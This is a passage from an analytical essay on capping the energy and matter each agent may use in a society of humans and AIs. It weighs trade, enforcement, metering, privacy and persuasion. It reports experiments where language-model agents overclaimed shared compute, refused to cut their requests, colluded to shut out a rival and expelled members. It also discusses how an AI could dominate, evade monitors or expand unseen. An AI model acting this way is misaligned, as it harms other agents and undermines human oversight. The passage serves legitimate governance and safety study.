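| No ceiling | $141 | 50% |

With a ceiling of 10 kilowatts, the society gets more than half of the possible gain from trade, and the inventor remains weak against a united majority. The temptation to cheat also falls because secret deals are less profitable. Without legal trade, a kilowatt is worth $4.50 more to the inventor than to a neighbour, but with this ceiling the difference is only about $1.06. Some legal trade may therefore make a cap easier to enforce.

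These figures look good partly because the square root makes the first few kilowatts the most valuable. If the inventor's earnings rose in proportion to energy, free trade would give the inventor all the energy and raise total earnings to $1,000, and a 10-kilowatt ceiling would keep only about 9% of the gain. The ceiling reduces earnings only slightly where extra energy soon loses its value, but substantially where it doesn't, as in research that needs one very large experiment.

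The neighbours may keep selling even after the buyer becomes threatening. Each of them sells only half a kilowatt, which hardly changes the danger, and receives the whole payment, while the added risk falls on all 100 agents. Each sale can therefore make sense for the seller even if the sales together are disastrous. The buyer's motives make this worse. An agent that expects to take everything once it is strong enough can outbid anyone who merely wants to heat a house, so the market would move energy to the most dangerous agent rather than the most productive one.

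Auctions with limited bids don't avoid this if some agents have much more money. In the Kelly mechanism, each agent's share of a resource equals its share of all the money bid, so an agent that bids ten times as much as another gets ten times as much of the resource. This rule is Tullock's formula with m equal to 1. Yao, Zhang and Chen (2026) used the Kelly mechanism in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* to test whether language-model agents coordinate or play selfishly.

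AI agents also may not trade as well as the theory assumes. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), language models took part in double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both call out prices, and approached the competitive price less reliably than humans do. In *BLAST* (2026), language-model agents traded rights to radio frequencies. When the traders differed from each other, their auctions led to slightly more unequal results than auctions among simple rule-based programs, with a Gini coefficient (0 means perfect equality) of about 0.16–0.17 against 0.13–0.14. When the traders were alike, there was no clear difference. So trade among current models may be less efficient than the inventor example suggests and lead to slightly more concentration.

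Renting is safer than selling. An agent that sells its allowance for good can't get it back if it later finds a better use for the energy, which is likely as efficiency rises. Sales can also concentrate allowances. A buyer that acquires five neighbours' allowances a year has 51 after a decade, including its own, and the sellers' successors have none. If all rentals last a day, the owners can cut off a threatening tenant within a day, provided they notice the threat and act together. The ceiling still has to cover owned and rented energy combined, because a tenant with half of all the energy can do a lot of damage in a day.

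### Personal energy and carbon quotas

People have designed fairly detailed schemes of this kind, mostly to deal with climate change. In 1996, the English writer David Fleming proposed what he later called Tradable Energy Quotas. An independent committee would set a national carbon budget that shrank every year. About 40% of the units, roughly matching households' part of national emissions, would be divided equally among all adults for free, and the government would auction the rest to companies and public bodies. Anyone who bought fuel or electricity would hand over units as well as money, and dirtier fuels would require more units. People who used little could sell their spare units to people who used a lot.

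Fleming's scheme caps total use and divides the initial rights equally, but it doesn't limit any individual's use, and companies can buy as many units as they can afford. For example, if ten adults start with 50 units each, nine could each use 40 and sell 10 to the tenth, who could then use 140. Total use would still be 500 units, as the scheme intends, and the nine sellers would have earned some money. But the tenth adult would use three and a half times as much as anyone else, and could use still more with more money. The scheme also counts carbon, so an agent with a gigawatt of solar panels would need hardly any units to run them.

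The British government studied personal carbon trading and shelved it in 2008 as ahead of its time and too expensive. To turn such a scheme into a cap on power, a society would have to count all free energy, include companies, and limit how many extra units anyone may buy. It should keep the equal share of units that each person gets at no charge, and the collection of units at the point of purchase. But a poor person could sell units needed for heating, so this basic share should probably not be for sale.

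Brazil rationed electricity in 2001, when a drought threatened its hydroelectric supply. The government aimed to cut use by about 20% and gave households quotas based on their past use. Households that exceeded their quotas faced surcharges and could have their power cut off, while large industrial users could trade their quotas. Basing quotas on past use is convenient in an emergency because it disrupts people's lives the least, but it is a poor way to prevent domination because it gives the largest allowances to the agents that are already the largest.

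### A cap as a target

Researchers have tested caps on AI agents only in small experiments. The most direct is Resource Commons, part of a larger study by Abdullah X (2026), *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*. In each of 960 one-round episodes, four agents shared 100 units of compute. Every agent saw how much compute each task needed and what it was worth, then made one request. If the requests totalled more than 100, the system reduced them in proportion. The agents' instructions were to maximise either their own payoff or the group's welfare.

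Under some of the rules, no request could count for more than 30 units. Abdullah X compared agents that knew this number with agents that didn't. The cap was identical in both cases, so any difference came from knowing it. The comparison covered agents whose task needed fewer than 30 units, and counted how many asked for exactly 30:

| Agents' goal | Cap hidden | Cap visible | Cap visible, plus advice to ask only for what the task needs |
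|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 0 of 256 | 7 of 256 | 0 of 256 |
| Total welfare | 2 of 256 | 16 of 256 | 0 of 256 |

Some agents treated the limit as a suggested amount. This affected at most about 6% of requests, but a published cap could slightly raise the use of agents that would otherwise have stayed well below it. One sentence of advice removed the effect. These agents had little reason to resist the advice, though, and an agent with a high shadow price would have more reason to.

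Agents told to care about everyone were more likely to ask for exactly 30. After the main analysis, Abdullah X found a related problem with GPT-4.1 Mini. With no cap, its efficiency was 0.997 when each agent pursued its own payoff but only 0.825 when each pursued total welfare. Some agents had reasoned that a goal for the whole group justified asking for more than their own task needed. When several did so, the proportional reduction took compute from the tasks that needed it. Under the total-welfare goal, every other rule did better:

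| Rule | GPT-4.1 Mini's efficiency (total-welfare goal) |
|---|---|
| No cap | 0.825 |
| Hidden cap | 0.958 |
| Visible cap | 0.903 |
| Visible cap and advice on need | 0.930 |
| Congestion pricing | 0.968 |

Congestion pricing, which discourages requests when the system is crowded, gave the best result. Abdullah X noticed this pattern only afterwards, in one model and 24 sets of tasks, so it remains a hypothesis to test. It suggests that well-intentioned agents still need a rule for dividing resources, and that a price may waste less than a cap. But a price alone wouldn't stop a rich agent from buying most of the compute.

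### A penalty that rewards overuse

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, tested what happens without individual caps. Five agents, which produced images, text, video, code and voice, shared a server with 20 teraflops of computing capacity for five rounds. Each asked for between 2 and 8 teraflops a round. If the total request X was no more than 20, everyone got what they asked for. If it was more, an agent that had asked for r received only

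r × (20/X)²

If all five ask for 4, each gets 4. If all five ask for 8, X is 40 and each gets 2, so half the server's capacity goes unused.

Huang and colleagues gave the agents three versions of their goals. One prioritized the agent's own work, one prioritized staying within the server's capacity, and one gave both goals without ranking them. The second and third versions led to less overuse than the first, but none eliminated it. Some agents kept refusing to lower their requests and relied on others to do so, even though all of them received reports on the losses after every round. Huang and colleagues conclude that prompts alone are not enough and that such systems may need better coordination or hard limits.

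The penalty rule explains much of this. Suppose four agents ask for 4 and the fifth asks for 8. The total is 24, so the fifth agent gets about 5.6, while the others drop to about 2.8. The fifth agent gains about 1.6 by triggering the penalty. Once the server is over capacity, an agent gets more by asking for more as long as its request is less than half the total. With these numbers, asking for 8 is always the best choice for an agent that cares only about its own compute. The agents were responding to a badly designed rule, so the experiment is only weak evidence that they are unusually selfish.

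A cap of 4 teraflops each would have prevented all the waste, but it would also have stopped the video agent from using capacity that the text agent didn't need. Letting the text agent rent out its spare capacity would solve that problem.

In another of their tests, equal budgets didn't stop two agents from shutting out a third. Agents A, B and C each had $180 and a job to run on one processor, in two stages of six and four hours. The three jobs needed 30 hours in total, but only 20 were available at the cheap rate of $30 an hour. An agent that had just finished a stage could promote one other agent to the front of the queue. A did this after its first stage in four of six trials, and it never promoted B, who was already next in line. When promotions were free, A and C tended to promote each other and use up all 20 cheap hours, so B couldn't finish. A fee of $80 per promotion made the alliance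 temporary.

An equal cap on cheap hours would have protected B but kept every agent from finishing its project. Each agent could have run its first stage, which takes 18 hours in all, but none could then have afforded the second. If the agents had owned equal shares of the cheap hours and could rent them out, A and C could still have finished by paying B out of the $500 bonus each received after the first stage, and B would have ended up with money instead of nothing. This is a strong argument for allowing some trade wherever a task needs more than an equal share.

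### Many rounds and real shortages

Agents that share a resource over many rounds can learn restraint or run it down. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four copies of a GPT, Gemini or Grok model share a renewable energy reserve. Each copy is told to keep its own electricity running, and the copies can't communicate. All three models preserve the reserve when demand is no higher than its maximum renewal rate, but overdraw it when demand is 10% or 20% higher. In the 20% case, the average reserve fell below its most productive level within five to seven rounds, which left the agents with less energy later.

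Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even purely self-interested agents would have preserved the reserve if they gave the future a reasonable weight. The models behaved like less patient versions of such agents. One advantage of a cap set at each agent's share of the renewal rate is that it would hardly constrain agents in times of plenty, since they overused the reserve only when energy was scarce. But it would constrain them during scarcity, when its shadow price, and so the temptation to break it, was high.

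Agents might also set caps for themselves. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five language-model agents manage a fishery for up to 12 rounds, propose laws written as computer code, and vote on them. Catch limits made up 47% of the 2,171 proposals, more than any other idea, and about a third of these passed. When fish were plentiful, all five agents survived in 75% of runs with self-government, compared with 52.5% without it, though that difference could be due to chance given the number of comparisons Rehm made. When fish were scarce, making laws hardly helped.

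Caps couldn't solve the hardest version because the five agents needed 35 fish a round, 7 each, and the lake could eventually supply only 28. The system also rejected any catch limit that would force an agent into poverty. In general, if n agents each have a floor of f, the supply must be at least nf, and no way of setting caps can make up a shortfall. Rehm found that a shared treasury of 100 units raised the success rate from 2.5% to 27.5%, and all five agents stayed in ten of those eleven successful runs. Giving the models more time to reason led to the same success rate, but in all eleven of those successful runs the group had removed members.

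Timing affected which laws the agents accepted. When Rehm replayed votes on one law under controlled conditions, the law passed 8% of the time if the ballot showed that it would expel a named agent at once, and 55% of the time if the expulsion would come only in a later crisis. Votes on budget cuts may well work the same way. If so, a society should agree on how caps will fall in a shortage before anyone knows who will lose the most. But voters may then approve harsh rules because they don't see whom the rules will hurt.

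These trials provide evidence about waste, restraint and the wording of rules, but they don't test domination. An agent in Resource Commons or on the shared server can take too much, but it can't use the extra compute to weaken a rival, and a large share in one round doesn't lead to a larger one in the next. Borah's king had power over the other agents because it had no cap and moved last, but the others couldn't use what they had taken to resist the king. The alliance in the processor queue got its power from reordering the queue, not from a larger budget. The groups were also tiny, and the software enforced every limit perfectly. A test of domination would let agents spend their resources on attacking, defending and forming alliances, and would vary the cap and the floor while keeping everything else the same. It could also estimate m, the exponent on which much of the case for a cap depends.

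## Measuring use and enforcing the limit

Outside small trials with language-model agents, a society would have to enforce the limit itself. It would have to assign each agent a budget, measure what the agent uses, detect overuse, and respond before the agent is too strong to stop. It may not have much time to respond. An agent that owned one of Drexler's tabletop factories could have about 17 million by the next daily inspection if their number doubled every hour.

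### What waste heat reveals

Nearly all the free energy an agent uses ends up as heat. A computer turns its electricity into heat almost at once, and a vehicle does so through friction and braking. Over any period,

heat given off = energy taken in − energy added to storage − energy passed to others

The agent has to get rid of this heat or it will overheat. In space it can do so only by radiating. An ideal radiator with area A and absolute temperature T gives off

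P = σAT⁴

where σ is again the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. At 300 kelvin this comes to about 459 watts per square metre, so an agent that uses one megawatt needs about 2,200 square metres of radiator, nearly a third of a football pitch. At 600 kelvin the radiator could be 16 times smaller, but it would still give off a megawatt. An observer who measures the total infrared glow can therefore estimate an agent's energy use without its cooperation.

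This is harder on Earth, where the surroundings are also at about 300 kelvin and most machines lose their heat to air or water. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) write in *How to Catch a GPU* that cooling equipment is the main feature that distinguishes data centres from other buildings in satellite images. They conclude, from a single published analysis, that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but do much worse below that. That is a thousand times a cap of 10 kilowatts, and Drexler's factories would pass it after 13 doublings, when there would be 8,192 of them. Satellites can therefore reveal a very large violation, but checking ordinary compliance requires a meter on each agent.

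Heat measurements also don't include energy that an agent has stored and not yet used, since a full fuel tank is as cool as an empty one. Inspectors can detect storage by comparing the heat an agent gives off with the energy it takes in. If an agent takes in one kilowatt and gives off 0.6, it is storing the other 0.4 or passing it to someone else, which adds up to about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in a year.

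Idle matter gives off no extra heat, so a cap on matter needs different methods, such as weighing deliveries and keeping inventories. Heat also does not show how efficiently an agent computes.

### Meters that already work in computing

Programmers have given software agents budgets since at least the 1990s, when the company General Magic built Telescript, a language for programs that travelled between computers to run errands such as buying theatre tickets. Each agent had a permit that could limit its age in seconds, its size in bytes, and its spending in "teleclicks", the network's unit of charge (General Magic, *Telescript Language Reference*, 1995).

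*Mobile Agent White Paper* (White, 1996) describes a system in which an agent that created another could not give it a larger allowance than its own, and any finite allowance it gave was deducted from its own. The system combined the permit an agent received when it was created with one from the operator of the computers it visited and another from the "place" it entered there. For each quantity, the lowest of the three limits applied. White explains that each party sets a limit because an errant agent threatens all three.

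Telescript's engine, the software that ran the agents, tracked their resource use as they worked. An agent could set itself a temporary limit below its real one. If it reached the temporary limit, the engine reported an error, and the agent could use the rest of its allowance to recover. The engine destroyed any agent that reached its real limit.

Ethereum, a network of computers that all run the same programs and check each other's results, measures computation in units called gas. According to *Gas and fees*, a page on the network's official website, a simple payment uses 21,000 units. Within a program, putting a number into working memory uses 3 units, and writing to a new slot of permanent storage uses 22,100. The sender sets a maximum in advance and gets back any unused gas. If the gas runs out before the program finishes, the network reverses the program's changes but doesn't refund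 the gas.

Gas limits each transaction, but it doesn't limit each agent, since anyone can pay for more transactions. The network also limits the total gas in each block, or batch of transactions, and raises the basic price by up to 12.5% after a full block. After 20 full blocks in a row, the price is more than ten times as high. No rule forbids an agent from taking all the capacity, but doing so would be very expensive.

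Operating systems use quotas to limit the resources programs can use. On Linux, for example, an administrator can allow a group of programs 50 milliseconds of processor time in every 100. Anything those programs start belongs to the same group, so they gain no processor time by copying themselves.

| Limit | What happens when the budget runs out |
|---|---|
| Telescript, temporary permit | The agent gets an error and can recover |
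| Telescript, permanent permit | The engine destroys the agent |
| Ethereum gas | The network reverses the changes and keeps the payment |
| Linux processor quota | The system pauses the programs until the next period |
| Linux memory limit | The system frees what memory it can, then kills a program |
| Disk quota | The system refuses to save more data |

Few of these responses suit a society that includes people. Destroying a shopping program does little harm, but killing a person for using too much electricity would be monstrous. Reversing the action is impossible once fuel has been burned. Pausing is a better model for energy. A supplier could reduce an agent's supply to its floor until its average use was back under the cap. Refusal is a better model for matter, because an agent at its limit could be refused further deliveries. Both prevent excess instead of punishing it, so the society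 wouldn't have to guess the agent's shadow price to set a large enough fine.

All these meters work because the software that counts usage also controls access to the resource. A Telescript agent couldn't run any instructions without the engine. But a physical agent can burn wood or put up a solar panel without asking anyone, so a society would have to watch the sources of energy as well as the agents.

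### Verifying limits on AI computing

Proposals for international agreements on AI face a narrower version of this problem because they require tracking only one kind of equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight of these proposals and divide the problem into three tasks: preventing forbidden work on chips that inspectors already monitor, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding undeclared existing chips.

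New chips are easier to track than existing ones because so few companies can make them. ASML builds all the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC makes almost all of those chips, and only three firms produce the fast memory they need. For existing chips, Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from Epoch AI that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, but Epoch's catalogue of large data centres locates only 15%. They expect finding existing chips to be the first task to fail as better software lets smaller clusters do dangerous things. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) similarly says that the value of checking how chips are used depends on how much of the total stock inspectors can monitor.

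A cap on matter and free energy couldn't be enforced by controlling a handful of factories, because sunlight, food, wood and scrap metal come from too many places. Controls on chips could support the cap by limiting how much agents compute, but they wouldn't limit how much agents burn or build.

For chips under monitoring, the simplest instrument is an electricity meter. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that training the language model BLOOM took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. A meter could easily distinguish that from an agent keeping to 10 kilowatts. Determining what the energy was used for is much harder. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tries to do so by using sensors to measure the electric current flowing into an Nvidia H200 chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain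 Covert Compute?*, found that power readings alone put only a weak limit on how much computing an operator could have done, though the limit tightens if inspectors can re-run the declared work. A cap in watts largely avoids this problem because the meter measures the capped quantity directly. A society would still face the problem if it wanted to lower only the part of the budget that agents use for computing.

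Chips could also count their own operations. Ansari describes a design by James Petrie in which small security blocks on a chip hold a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the chip needs a new licence. Ten thousand such blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. No working prototype exists, and Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for the chips to become common enough. Ansari rates 20 such mechanisms and finds that those most needed for treaties, including on-chip metering and built-in enforcement, are the least ready. Ansari also argues that the hardware needn't be impossible to tamper with, as long as tampering leaves evidence, which is the standard nuclear inspectors use.

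The parties also have to trust the meter. If one side builds it, the other may suspect that it under-reports or spies. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would tap an AI cluster's network traffic and preserve evidence that both rivals could accept. A society with a cap would need something similar for energy, since a member that controlled everyone's meters could falsely accuse any other member of exceeding the cap.

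Even accurate meters can raise more false alarms than correct ones when few agents exceed the cap. Suppose a society checks a million agents and 100 of them are over the cap. If the meters detect 99% of the violators and wrongly flag 0.1% of the other agents, they produce 99 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. An alarm should therefore lead to a second measurement before anyone cuts off an agent's power.

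*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two countries to pause advanced AI, which either might secretly break. The agreement can hold if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either side gains from cooperating. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project would catch up with the frozen frontier sooner and leave the other side less time to react. In one of Gan's examples, cooperation can last until month 18.9. A cap on each agent's energy would stop energy budgets from growing, but as efficiency rose, a violation of the same size would become dangerous more quickly, so inspectors would have to work faster every year.

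Most of this work stops at detecting violations. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what should happen after inspectors find a violation and what response would deter violations.

### Programs proved to stay within a budget

Omohundro preferred to constrain an early AI system by proving in advance that it would stay within its limits. His slides list the properties he wanted: the program runs only on specified hardware, uses only specified resources, shuts down reliably under specified conditions and improves itself only in specified ways. The slides also require that any computation the program starts "won't violate these properties", so the resource limit covers those computations too.

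Engineers prove such a property by writing an exact mathematical description of the hardware, operating system and programming language, then showing that no possible run of the program breaks the limit. If a program repeats one step at most a million times and each repetition uses at most a millijoule, it can't use more than 1,000 joules. Mathematics can establish the maximum number of repetitions with certainty, but the millijoule figure comes from the description of the chip. If a hot chip uses two millijoules per repetition, the program can exceed its budget even though the proof contains no mistake.

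Omohundro made this point himself, and added that today's hardware isn't designed for accurate modelling. He also pointed out that a proof about physical equipment can give only a probability, because a cosmic ray may flip a bit of memory. Engineers can reduce such errors by doing everything twice, as in Omohundro's example of the early computer Univac I, which had two arithmetic units and compared their results. Duplication helps less if an agent deliberately looks for conditions that make both copies fail. Drexler's machines might be easier to model, since their designs specify the position of every atom.

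The proof also has to cover every layer, including the compiler that translates source code into a program. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed that a compromised compiler can produce a compromised program from flawless source code. Omohundro proposed building up trust from proof checkers, which are short enough for people to inspect directly.

To enforce a limit, it would often be enough to prove things about the meter, which is much simpler than the agent's mind and doesn't change when the agent learns something new. Ethereum, for example, stops a program when its gas runs out, without analyzing what the program does. In his 2009 slides, Omohundro calls for hardware "provably isolated from its software", which would prevent an agent from changing the machine that counts its use, however clever it became.

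None of this works for people or companies, which have no source code, or for an AI that somebody builds without a proof. Omohundro's slides give a rough timetable for shaping AI systems: internal constraints such as proofs immediately, the choice of goals in the medium term, and external forces such as monitoring and policing in the long term. A society of humans, AIs and hybrids would need the external forces from the start.

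### The enforcer's own power

The most serious objection to a cap is that whoever enforces it must be stronger than any agent under it, and so becomes the danger that the cap was meant to remove. Omohundro wrote in 2013 that anyone who wants confidence in stopping harmful systems has to know what multiple of their resources an enforcer needs. Tullock's contest function gives an answer. To win with probability p, the enforcer needs

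(p / (1 − p))^(1/m)

times the violator's resources. For a 99% chance, that is 99 times if m is 1, about 10 times if m is 2 and about 3 times if m is 4. A permanent police force of that size would be the largest agent in the society, and the cap couldn't apply to it.

These multiples may be too low. Omohundro argued that harmful systems can use their resources more efficiently because they ignore the restrictions that make other systems safe, so an enforcer that follows the rules needs more resources to match them. He also expected some weaker defenders to hold out against stronger attackers, which would help violators resist an honest police force as well as helping citizens resist a corrupt one.

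Omohundro's 2009 design has no permanent police force. Members monitor each other, groups of them enforce the rules, and others check on the monitors. Every member stays within the cap, so a force stronger than any single member exists only while a group acts together. If m is 2, stopping a violator at twice the cap takes about 20 members who are at the cap, and stopping one at a thousand times the cap takes 10,000. Early detection therefore answers much of the objection, because it reduces the force a society must be able to assemble. The calculation assumes that the members unite, which matters a great deal when m is above 1.

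Members may not take part in enforcement, since it uses some of each participant's resources but protects everyone. Suppose 25 members are available, 20 are enough, and taking part uses one unit of energy. Each member would like to be among the five who stay at home. Omohundro suggests "punishing non-punishers" in his slides. If the others notice an absence 30% of the time and then refuse the absentee trade worth five units, a member who stays at home loses 1.5 units on average, which is more than the one unit used by joining.

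Someone then has to punish the members who go on trading with the absentees. A rule that members may trade only with those in good standing, and lose their own standing if they break it, can cover every level of punishment. If everyone expects the others to follow the rule, members rarely have to enforce it. But they need to agree on who is in good standing, so the records have to be public and hard to falsify. Members also have to act quickly, because a violator may double while a large group is still discussing the evidence.

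The same mechanism can also enforce a bad rule. A majority could declare a small member in violation, divide up its budget and punish anyone who objected. According to the slides, some social contracts "go against every member's preferences", and punishment could keep such a contract in place because no member dares to be the first to ignore it. Shared enforcement makes it hard for one agent to dominate, but it doesn't protect minorities. They would need something like a constitutional right to keep their floor whatever the majority decides.

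An enforcer could also use little matter and free energy and still have enormous power. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include kill-switches, which let an authority turn chips off. Someone with a switch for every agent's power supply could rule everyone else while obeying the cap. Dividing control of the switch reduces this danger. If turning off an agent takes 67 of 100 keyholders, 66 conspirators can't misuse the switch, but 34 can protect a violator by refusing to act. No threshold solves both problems, because raising it makes abuse harder but protecting violators easier.

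The objection is convincing against a permanent enforcer whose resources far exceed the cap, but much weaker against a coalition that catches violations early, works from evidence everyone can check, and has no single point of control. Omohundro thought a credible enforcing force would make peaceful negotiation more likely to succeed. If so, the coalition might rarely have to fight. We don't know whether very capable agents would form such a coalition in time, and no experiment has tested it.

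### Noticing every attempt to expand

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the law should let AIs own property, make contracts and sue, so that they would gain more from trading with humans than from fighting them. An objection raised in an online discussion of the paper applies equally to a cap. When humans see someone gaining power outside the normal checks, they band together to stop them. To do the same with AIs, a society would have to notice every attempt at expansion, and self-replicating machines could try to expand wherever there is energy, including underground, elsewhere in the solar system and around other stars.

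Another participant replied that other AIs would be the best protection, since none of them would want to be dominated either. Seth Herd, who had earlier suggested capping the wealth AIs may own, agreed that AIs could balance one another in this way but doubted it would last. He thought nobody could adequately monitor all of space, so humanity should aim for a single dominant system or a small fixed coalition that stops others from building advanced AI.

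This objection has some force, because a society that notices each attempt with a probability of 99.9% has only a 37% chance of noticing all of 1,000 independent attempts. However, it only has to notice an attempt before it becomes too large to stop, and an expansion gives off more heat as it grows. A large one would stand out clearly against the cold background of space to anyone looking in the right direction.

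Distance is a bigger problem. Light from the nearest star beyond the Sun takes more than four years to arrive, so a society would see an expansion there at least four years late and need at least four more to reach it. Realistically, it could prevent such an expansion only at the start of the journey. The cap helps, because accelerating one kilogram to a tenth of the speed of light takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules, as much as an agent capped at 10 kilowatts could use in 1,400 years. But leaving the Earth for another part of the solar system takes only about 6 × 10⁷ joules per kilogram, or less than two hours of the same allowance, not counting the inefficiency of rockets. A capped society might thus keep its members from reaching the stars quickly, but it would have to inspect what leaves the Earth and keep watching the solar system.

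Herd's alternative abandons the aim of the cap, at least in the version with one dominant system. That version may be safer if the system is benevolent, but everyone else then depends on it staying benevolent. A small fixed coalition is closer to shared enforcement, though everyone outside the coalition would have no say.

### The cost to privacy

To catch short bursts and agents that claim several budgets, a cap needs frequent measurements and a record of which agent each meter belongs to. Such records can compromise privacy. Anyone who sees a household's electricity use from minute to minute can tell when the residents get up, go out and go to bed. In 2009 the Dutch Senate blocked a law that would have made smart meters compulsory, largely because of such privacy concerns. White wrote that "anonymity is precluded" in Telescript, because its agents couldn't hide or falsify whom they represented.

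A meter can take a reading every second without reporting each one. It could compare each reading with the cap, delete it, and send one message a day confirming that the agent had stayed within its budget. Inspectors would not learn when the agent slept or what it was working on. This is the idea behind the "provably limited monitoring" in Omohundro's slides, which would reveal "only what's specified". The slides also mention oblivious computing, which processes data without revealing it to whoever runs the computer. In 2013 Omohundro hoped that intelligent systems could look for precisely defined dangers while provably keeping everything else private. Ansari, however, considers privacy-preserving verification not yet good enough for treaties.

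A cap is less intrusive to enforce than most alternatives. Inspectors can enforce a limit of 10 kilowatts by measuring only an agent's power use, whereas enforcing a ban on designing weapons requires them to know what the agent is thinking about. But enforcing the bans that have to accompany a cap may require this more intrusive kind of surveillance.

It is also hard to search for undeclared resources without invading privacy. A sealed meter protects the privacy of agents that have one, but finding agents without one means looking into buildings, tracing deliveries and questioning people. Most of this intrusion falls on innocent agents. A society could limit it by requiring evidence before a search, as many legal systems do, and by concentrating on places that use far more energy than their declared occupants should. It would then miss some small violations, which is tolerable if a violator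 has to become much larger before it can threaten a united majority.

The limits on monitoring can change. After a frightening incident, members may vote to let the meters report more, and data that inspectors collect for one purpose can be used for another. Omohundro's slides propose formal procedures for changing the social contract and further constraints to keep it stable. Consistent with that approach, a society could require a large majority to widen the monitoring and make each extension expire unless members renew it. These rules would also slow the response to a new danger that the meters weren't built to detect.

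## Influence that needs little matter or energy

Even a perfect meter measures only the matter and free energy an agent uses itself. An agent that gets a thousand others to work on its projects can stay within its own budget, and so can each of the others. This is *indirect influence*, which means changing outcomes by steering how other agents use their budgets. If it is effective enough and takes little enough matter and energy, an agent can dominate a society without exceeding the cap.

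### The objection that advantage moves

The 2026 Effective Altruism Forum essay *Why even a civilisation of geniuses would still face capture* makes this objection with a thought experiment about a society of AI minds that are equally brilliant and free of greed. One of them uses its computing power a little better than the rest, gets slightly ahead, and uses its lead to acquire more. The others respond by capping how much compute anyone may hold. The minds then compete for data, algorithms, control over physical machines, and influence over who writes the rules, which the author considers the most dangerous of these.

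The argument has five premises:

1. Every agent wants to survive and improve, and needs a limited resource to do so.
2. An agent that is slightly ahead can use its lead to get further ahead.
3. The damage from domination falls on the others first, so an agent that foresees the damage still has no reason to stop.
4. A cap on one resource leaves other lasting advantages uncapped.
5. An agent can turn any lasting advantage into leverage over the others.

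The author concludes that a single cap can't prevent domination and a society has to limit every way agents can turn an advantage into power.

The essay offers no formal model or data, so its premises have only their plausibility to support them. The fifth premise is the weakest, because a cap fails only if the substitutes work nearly as well as the capped resource. When the law limited their spending, Brazilian candidates moved some of their campaigning to Facebook, but sitting mayors lost much of their advantage under the lower limit. A cap on matter and free energy covers more than a cap on compute, since it limits how many machines an agent can hold. It does little to limit an agent's data, which weighs almost nothing, or its use of more efficient algorithms.

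The author adds that making compute credits expire wouldn't help, because agents would store their advantage in something that doesn't expire. The same applies to energy savings that shrink over time. An agent could use its energy to build a reputation before the savings shrink.

### Persuasion

A language model with 100 billion parameters needs about 10¹⁴ operations to write a message of a few hundred words. On a B200 chip running at a tenth of its rated speed, that takes about 440 joules. An agent capped at one kilowatt could therefore write a million personal messages in five days. If it persuaded one recipient in a hundred to devote a tenth of a one-kilowatt budget to its cause, it would direct a megawatt, a thousand times its own cap. It would direct less if other agents were competing for the same recipients' attention.

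Current AI agents seem fairly easy to persuade. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, cites an experiment that added one persuasive adversary to a group debate. The group's accuracy fell by 10 to 40 percentage points, and more than 30% of the group moved towards a false answer.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested how many agents it takes to change a population's habits. Pairs of agents each chose one of two letters and scored points if they matched. Once everyone had settled on the same letter, the researchers added "committed" agents that always chose the other one. The share needed to convert everyone ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model. In the 2% case the population was 48, so one committed agent was enough.

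But small groups succeeded when they pushed towards a letter that the agents already favoured. One model's agents even abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. The agents gave up nothing by changing letters, so this is weak evidence that one agent could get others to give up energy they want for themselves. For human conventions, *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) gives a critical share of about 25% in a laboratory experiment and 3.5% to 40% across studies. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) adds that the share depends on who meets whom.

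### Reputation

A reputation is only a record in other agents' memories or in a shared database, but it affects the budgets of everyone who consults it before deciding whom to trade with or believe. Some evidence comes from Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,040 posts from the forum's first twelve days. Attention was far more unequal than effort, with a Gini coefficient of 0.992 for upvotes and 0.601 for posts. Early accounts collected many more upvotes, partly because they had longer to do so. According to *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026), the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions.

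These positions didn't last. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) measured influence day by day and found that it became much less concentrated after the first few days, and that the most influential agents kept changing. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) describes a small core of well-connected agents as driving the platform's behaviour, but a skewed network doesn't show that the same agents stay at the centre. Nobody could verify which accounts were AI agents.

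An agent can also build a false reputation by creating many identities that vouch for each other. Reid and colleagues note that security researchers could trace Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents to about 17,000 humans, or roughly 88 agents per person. Counting all the ratings from one lineage or owner as a single rating would remove much of this advantage.

### Bottlenecks and rules

Suppose a society's agents find each other through one registry. At one kilobyte per agent, a registry of a million agents fits on a memory card that weighs less than a gram. A cap prevents the registry's owner from collecting other agents' energy, but not from requiring them to work on its projects in exchange for a listing. If 10,000 agents with one kilowatt each must spend 5% of their budgets on those projects, the owner directs 500 kilowatts.

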